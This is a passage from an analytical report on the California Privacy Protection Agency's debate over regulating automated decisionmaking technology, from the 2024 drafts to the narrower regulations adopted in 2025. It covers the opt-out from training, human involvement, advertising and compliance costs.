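The California Privacy Protection Agency argued that the rules should cover training because some harms begin before anyone uses the finished system. A model may leak information that identifies people in its training data, and those people usually have no say in the training and may not know about it. The agency cited researchers who had got around generative models' restrictions and extracted personal information. This is its best evidence, because the models could not have revealed that information unless developers had trained them on it.

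Some of its other evidence is weaker. The agency wrote that these models had leaked users' messages and payment details, citing OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT outage in March 2023. But a bug in the software around the model caused that leak, and leaving people's data out of training would not have prevented it.

The agency's evidence on deepfakes, including an FBI warning about extortion, concerns what people do with finished tools, and one could argue that the state should regulate those uses directly. The agency answered that developers should assess the risk before training because victims have little recourse once such images circulate. That is a reasonable argument for a risk assessment but a weaker one for the opt-out, since a person who keeps their photographs out of the training data can still become the subject of a deepfake.

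The CPPA transcript of the 8 March 2024 meeting shows that some people wanted more control over training. Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association, which represents artists in film and video games, told the board that artists' personal and private works had been scraped from the internet. She did not address the draft's training lists. She asked how her group could meet Soltani, and he pointed her to the agency's contact address. An opt-out under a privacy law would have helped these artists only where their work contained personal information.

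At the same meeting, de la Torre explained purpose limitation, the principle that a business cannot collect data for one purpose and then simply use it for another. California's regulations already had a version of this principle, which she wanted to bring closer to Europe's and Colorado's. A company that wanted to train a model on old customer records might therefore have had to justify the new use even without the draft opt-out. The opt-out would have let consumers refuse even when the company could justify the use.

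The objection to "capable of" is that it imposes duties on developers based on uses they may never make of a model. The parcel company would have had to offer an opt-out because its model could screen job applicants, even if nobody used it that way. The best reply is that by the time an employer uses the model in hiring, the training is over and it is too late to opt out. The agency did not make this argument when it explained the two lists. It repeated the phrase and described the harms of training in general, without addressing how many models the phrase would cover.

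Soltani told the board in March that, in his personal opinion, many of the letters the agency had received showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of what our regulations cover and don't cover". He was speaking about the drafts generally and hoped that public sessions would clear this up. Explanation alone could not have settled what the training provisions covered, because the draft did not define "capable". The agency could have tied the opt-out to the uses a developer intended or permitted, but this would have missed some uses that nobody had planned when the training began.

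## The arguments for broad and narrow rules, and what survived

By March 2024 the board's members accepted that the law required some rules on ADMT, but they disagreed about how many tools and decisions the rules should cover. The dispute over the word "capable" was part of that disagreement. The majority supported the broad version through November, but in 2025 the board dropped much of it.

### The case for broad rules

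On the board, Le argued most directly for wide coverage. According to the CPPA transcript of the March meeting, he called "the use of data to make a decision about me" a privacy harm in itself. Mactaggart objected that the draft's list of significant decisions covered most of the economy. Le answered that Californians most needed stronger rights in jobs, housing and credit, given the bias in automated decision systems and the state's racial wealth gap.

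He also had a tactical reason to start with a broad draft. Cutting it later would lower its estimated cost, while expanding a narrow draft would raise the estimate. He was certain industry would point out anything excessive, but groups that wanted wider rules had fewer people to send. Urban found this persuasive. She did not think the board could settle the definitions by itself, and wanted detailed comments from businesses that used the technology. In November she reminded opponents of the agency's legal mandate and added that the text would be easiest to revise during formal rulemaking.

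Consumer Reports offered evidence of public demand. At the November meeting, its AI policy specialist, Grace Gedye, described a national survey of more than 2,000 adults (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session*, 2024). Majorities were uncomfortable with algorithms judging job interviews or screening tenants, and even more people wanted to know what information a hiring system had used about them and to correct any mistakes. These findings support the notice and access rights more directly than the opt-out. Gedye also mentioned a hiring tool that rated candidates more highly if their video showed a bookshelf behind them, which an applicant could hardly have guessed without an explanation.

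EPIC wanted the public to see the risk assessments. One of its lawyers, Kara Williams, argued that academics and advocates could then help the agency review them, and that businesses would improve their practices if they knew outsiders would read the assessments. Her proposal addressed a weakness in the draft, since the annual filings would have revealed little.

Labor groups supported the rules but thought staff had already weakened them too much. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said California was the only place in the country where workers were starting to gain basic rights over their data. She wanted the board to restore a meaningful opt-out for workers because the March exceptions let employers refuse in so many cases. Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association wanted notices because unions use them to organize and to bargain over new technology.

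### The case for narrow rules

Mactaggart had led the campaign for Proposition 24, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of privacy law. He argued that the drafts would damage privacy. In November he told the board that almost any business that used software would have to file a risk assessment. The agency could not review tens of thousands of them, he said, and the paperwork would take staff away from enforcement.

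Mactaggart thought the agency should regulate risky activities regardless of the technology behind them. He argued that a loan refusal matters however the bank reached it, and that automation might even be better for privacy because no employee reads the file. He recalled that Soltani, then his consultant, had persuaded him to leave particular technologies out of the statute because they would change.

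Mactaggart was recalling an earlier job, and his account doesn't show what Soltani thought of the ADMT drafts. In March, Soltani called the initiative's purpose of protecting consumer privacy the agency's "guiding light", and acknowledged that the agency also had to consider innovation and harmonize with other laws. He did not endorse either side's definition.

Mactaggart wanted some rules. He called it "creepy" for an algorithm to tell a boss to fire someone who might become pregnant. He proposed that the rules cover the denial of an essential service and drop the phrase "access to". He also proposed that consumers have no opt-out if a person was materially involved in the decision. In November he went further and asked the board to take the risk assessment and ADMT articles out of the package and advance the rest. He said he had heard for a year that the board would narrow the text later,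 but "nothing really gets changed".

De la Torre did not vote with the majority, but she agreed that workers needed protection and that Californians should not have weaker rights than people in Colorado. She worried that constant pre-use notices would become "wallpaper", like the chemical warnings that Californians see everywhere and no longer read.

She also expected a lawsuit over the agency's authority and worried that the board would struggle to win it without the vote of Mactaggart, who had drafted the law. Mactaggart replied, "I don't think I'm that special." Worthe thought the vote that mattered would be the one to adopt final rules.

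The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected most strongly to the opt-out from training. Its representative, Ronak Daylami, argued in March that the opt-out would make models worse and more biased. Daylami also argued that it would require more processing of personal data, because developers do not normally identify individuals during training and would have to do so to remove them. De la Torre distinguished "thinking with data" from "acting with data", and also worried that systems trained on too little data might discriminate.

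Le conceded part of this, saying that one person's absence would hardly change a large dataset but that millions of opt-outs might, especially if they came mostly from one demographic group. Nobody at either meeting estimated how many people would opt out, so the bias argument is plausible but speculative. The point about identification is stronger, although a developer could remove people before training starts, while their names are still attached to the data.

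### Whether a privacy agency could regulate decisions and AI

The wording of the ADMT delegation favored the agency, but the agency's authority over risk assessments was less clear. The CCPA requires these assessments where processing puts consumers' "privacy or security" at significant risk, and Mactaggart noted that this provision does not mention automated decisions. He doubted that bias in a hiring system, even if unjust, was a privacy matter. Consumers could already ask to see and correct their information under other parts of the law.

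Urban replied that personal information does no harm until someone does something with it. By that reasoning, a lender that refuses a loan because of wrong or irrelevant information does the kind of harm a privacy law is meant to prevent. She called both positions reasonable. Her reading fits the CCPA's definition of profiling but has no obvious limit, because almost every decision about a person uses information about them. Mactaggart's reading avoids that problem but leaves out people whom a company harms by using information it collected lawfully and kept secure.

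Business groups also objected to the agency regulating AI. Julian Canete of the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce said in November that nothing in Proposition 24 authorized it to do so, and that businesses would pay to comply twice if the legislature later passed conflicting laws. Several speakers thought the drafts conflicted with Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI.

Laird had told the board in March that he saw no inconsistency with the order. The agency had briefed the governor's office on the new draft and received no comments. Le, who had worked with that office on implementing the order, explained that the order mainly concerned state agencies' own use of generative AI, while the agency's rules covered businesses. He was right about the order, but he overstated the difference in November when he said that the rules were "not focused on generative AI" and that people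 kept confusing the two. The proposal named generative models among the systems whose training required a risk assessment, and opponents had a reasonable case that this part of the text went beyond decisions about consumers.

### Whether a tool that only informs a human should count

Mactaggart objected mainly to covering software that a person uses as a "key factor" in a decision. He said people have worked this way for decades, and that a lender who spends a long time studying several reports before deciding on a loan would still be using ADMT. Some of his other examples were weaker. He said a credit report would count, but Shaikh answered that the draft exempted information already subject to federal credit reporting law. He also suggested that customers could opt out of Amazon's delivery software, which depended on reading "access to" essential goods broadly enough to cover a van's route.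 Shaikh offered to revise the phrase.

Mactaggart preferred Colorado's approach, which lets a business refuse an opt-out when a person is involved in the decision. Le thought the California draft reached nearly the same result, since a business could refuse if it offered a human appeal. Mactaggart considered the difference important because a company with a human decision-maker would have to set up an appeals process in California but not in Colorado. Shaikh added that Colorado requires its version of a risk assessment whatever the level of human involvement, so Colorado's rules supported Mactaggart's position on opt-outs but not on assessments.

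Civil society groups thought even "key factor" was too narrow. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said companies almost always describe their tools as one consideration among many. A company that decided its tool was not a key factor would not have to disclose it, so nobody outside the company could challenge that judgment. He cited the news organization ProPublica's reports on the health insurer Cigna, which had used an algorithm to reject in bulk claims that doctors were supposed to review. Gedye pointed to New York City's law on bias in hiring software, where researchers found that a similar limit had hampered compliance.

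O'Neal explained why a human reviewer may defer to a tool even without being ordered to. In the California Nurses Association's survey, many nurses said they risked discipline if they did not follow an algorithm's recommendation. Time pressure and fear of liability also lead them to defer. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said, when discussing appeals, that people tend to accept a system's output even when it is clearly wrong, as when facial recognition misidentifies someone.

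This evidence is a good reason to distrust a rule that merely requires human involvement. It is less useful for choosing a threshold, because a company can misreport a "key factor" as easily as a human review. In March, Le suggested a numerical test under which the agency could treat a company's decisions matching the tool's output about four times in five as a sign that the tool was determining them. The test would at least have given investigators something to measure, though an accurate tool and a careful reviewer would also agree most of the time. Staff did not add it to the November proposal.

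### Advertising to a company's own customers

Advertisers focused on the opt-out from behavioral advertising, which covered a business's use of its own customers' data. Lou Mastria of the Digital Advertising Alliance compared it to asking a shopkeeper not to make recommendations. He said about 20 other states had passed privacy laws without this limit. Other industry speakers said the original CCPA reflected a bargain in which businesses could keep using their own customers' data and consumers could restrict its sale to others. Ryan Allain of the California Retailers Association warned that online stores would have to build a second version of their sites for customers who opted out.

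Anika Gandhi, who teaches woodworking online, said that digital advertising brought in 40% of her revenue and that extra notices would drive visitors away. Her testimony clearly affected Le, who mentioned her twice. The rules might not have applied to her, because the CCPA covers only businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of personal information they handle. Even so, the rules might still have reduced what advertisers paid her.

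Worthe asked staff to explain what he called "a pretty strange restriction". Laird said the concern was that a company could use a customer's behavior to infer things the customer had never disclosed. Shaikh stressed that the rule would not prohibit the advertising. A customer could refuse it, much as people unsubscribe from an email list. Le gave the example of a company using what it knows about vulnerable customers to aim loans or for-profit colleges at them.

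Mactaggart said the drafters had never intended to restrict a business's advertising to its own customers. He also claimed that people could opt out of contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the page rather than the reader. He was probably wrong, because the draft made an exception for advertising that involved no profile.

His argument about intent was stronger. The CCPA's drafters had given consumers a right to stop the sharing of data for cross-context advertising, but no matching right for a company's own advertising. Urban's best answer was that the law separately requires an opt-out that includes profiling, and that its definition of profiling is broad enough to cover a shop studying its own customers. Both readings are possible, but so many participants remembered the bargain that it would be hard to overturn by regulation. The provision lost its most likely defender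 in November, when Le said he was "responsive" to the complaint.

### Whether the benefits justified the cost

California requires a standardized regulatory impact assessment for its most expensive rules. The agency's economists estimated what businesses would spend on compliance, projected the effects on the state's economy, and compared the proposal with alternatives. Speakers in November repeatedly quoted the assessment's estimates: $3.5 billion in initial costs, about $1 billion a year for the next ten years, $27 billion in lost output, and 98,000 lost jobs. They also said that two-thirds of the affected businesses were small.

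The economists expected the costs to come early and the benefits to grow later, largely from less cybercrime. Some opponents described the 98,000 jobs as a net loss over a decade or more, which left out this later improvement. Others thought the estimate was too low. Keilen Fong of the CalAsian Chamber said CalChamber's own analysis had put the cost higher. Tasia Kieffer of the Los Angeles County Business Federation complained that the assessment contained no empirical data showing tangible benefits.

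Laird told the board that the state's Department of Finance had generally agreed with the method and had asked only for more explanation of a few economic effects. That is some reassurance, but a ten-year forecast of jobs and output depends on many assumptions that nobody could check in advance.

The totals were also a poor guide to the ADMT rules, because they covered the whole package. Mactaggart, who supported the cybersecurity audits, put the cost of the rules he opposed at $1.4 billion. The benefits likewise included less cybercrime, which is a reason to require security audits but has little bearing on whether a rejected tenant should get an explanation.

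The board had to weigh the dollar cost of the ADMT rules against benefits that nobody had priced. Gedye had described one of these benefits in March. If a screening tool confuses an apartment hunter with a namesake who has a criminal record, the applicant needs to find out before every other apartment is gone. Le still wanted protections for cases like this, but by November he expected to narrow the text to something that "isn't $3.5 billion".

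### What the board deleted and what it kept

Soltani left the California Privacy Protection Agency in January 2025, while it was still collecting comments. In April the board told staff to narrow the text, and later that month Newsom wrote to the agency urging the same. On 1 May the board approved a revised version. The agency took comments on the changes from 9 May to 2 June, according to its official rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. The board adopted the regulations on 24 July, this time unanimously. The Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions had until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

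| Provision in the November 2024 proposal | Approved regulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADMT includes tools that are a key factor in a human's decision | ADMT must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Narrowed |
| Significant decisions include insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Finance, housing, education, work and healthcare remain | Narrowed |
| Notice, opt-out and access for extensive profiling | No such rights unless the business uses ADMT for a significant decision | Deleted |
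| Risk assessment for profiling at work, in education and in public places | Kept for work and education; for places, only inferences from presence in sensitive locations, such as clinics and places of worship | Narrowed |
| Opt-out and risk assessment for behavioral advertising | No separate category | Deleted |
| Notice and opt-out for training ADMT | None | Deleted |
| Risk assessment for training ADMT or AI | Kept for training ADMT for significant decisions, and for facial recognition and similar technologies | Narrowed |

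Mactaggart won most of what he asked for on human involvement. Under the approved definition, a tool substantially replaces human decision-making if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. But the board also responded to the critics of rubber-stamping. Review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A doctor who approves a batch of denials without reading them would not meet this test. Scherer's objection still applies in part, because the business judges whether its own reviewers qualify, and the people affected may never learn that it used a tool.

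The regulations also dropped "access to" and now cover decisions to provide or deny a service. They explicitly exclude advertising from the definition of a significant decision. Consumers kept the older CCPA right to stop businesses from selling their data or sharing it for cross-context advertising. A business that sells or shares data this way must still conduct a risk assessment.

The board avoided the hardest question about its authority by removing the definition of AI and the references to generative models and deepfakes. It also replaced "capable of being used" with a test based on the business's intent, which covers uses that the business plans, markets or permits others to make. A developer that sells a model for screening job applicants is therefore still covered if only its customers do the screening. The board turned the ban on processing whose risks outweigh its benefits into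 a statement of the risk assessment's goal, which is closer to the CCPA's wording and probably harder to enforce.

Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the ADMT rules from $834 million to $143 million. Most of the saving came from businesses that would no longer have to comply, so it also reflects protection the board gave up.

In the earlier examples, a rideshare company whose software assigns work and sets pay without a human reviewer must still give its drivers a notice and an explanation, and must let them opt out unless it qualifies for an exception. The grocery chain that follows shoppers' phones around its stores no longer has to let them opt out of the tracking. The parcel company can also train its language model on customers' messages without offering an opt-out, and the training provision no longer requires a risk assessment if the company intends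 the model only to answer questions about deliveries.
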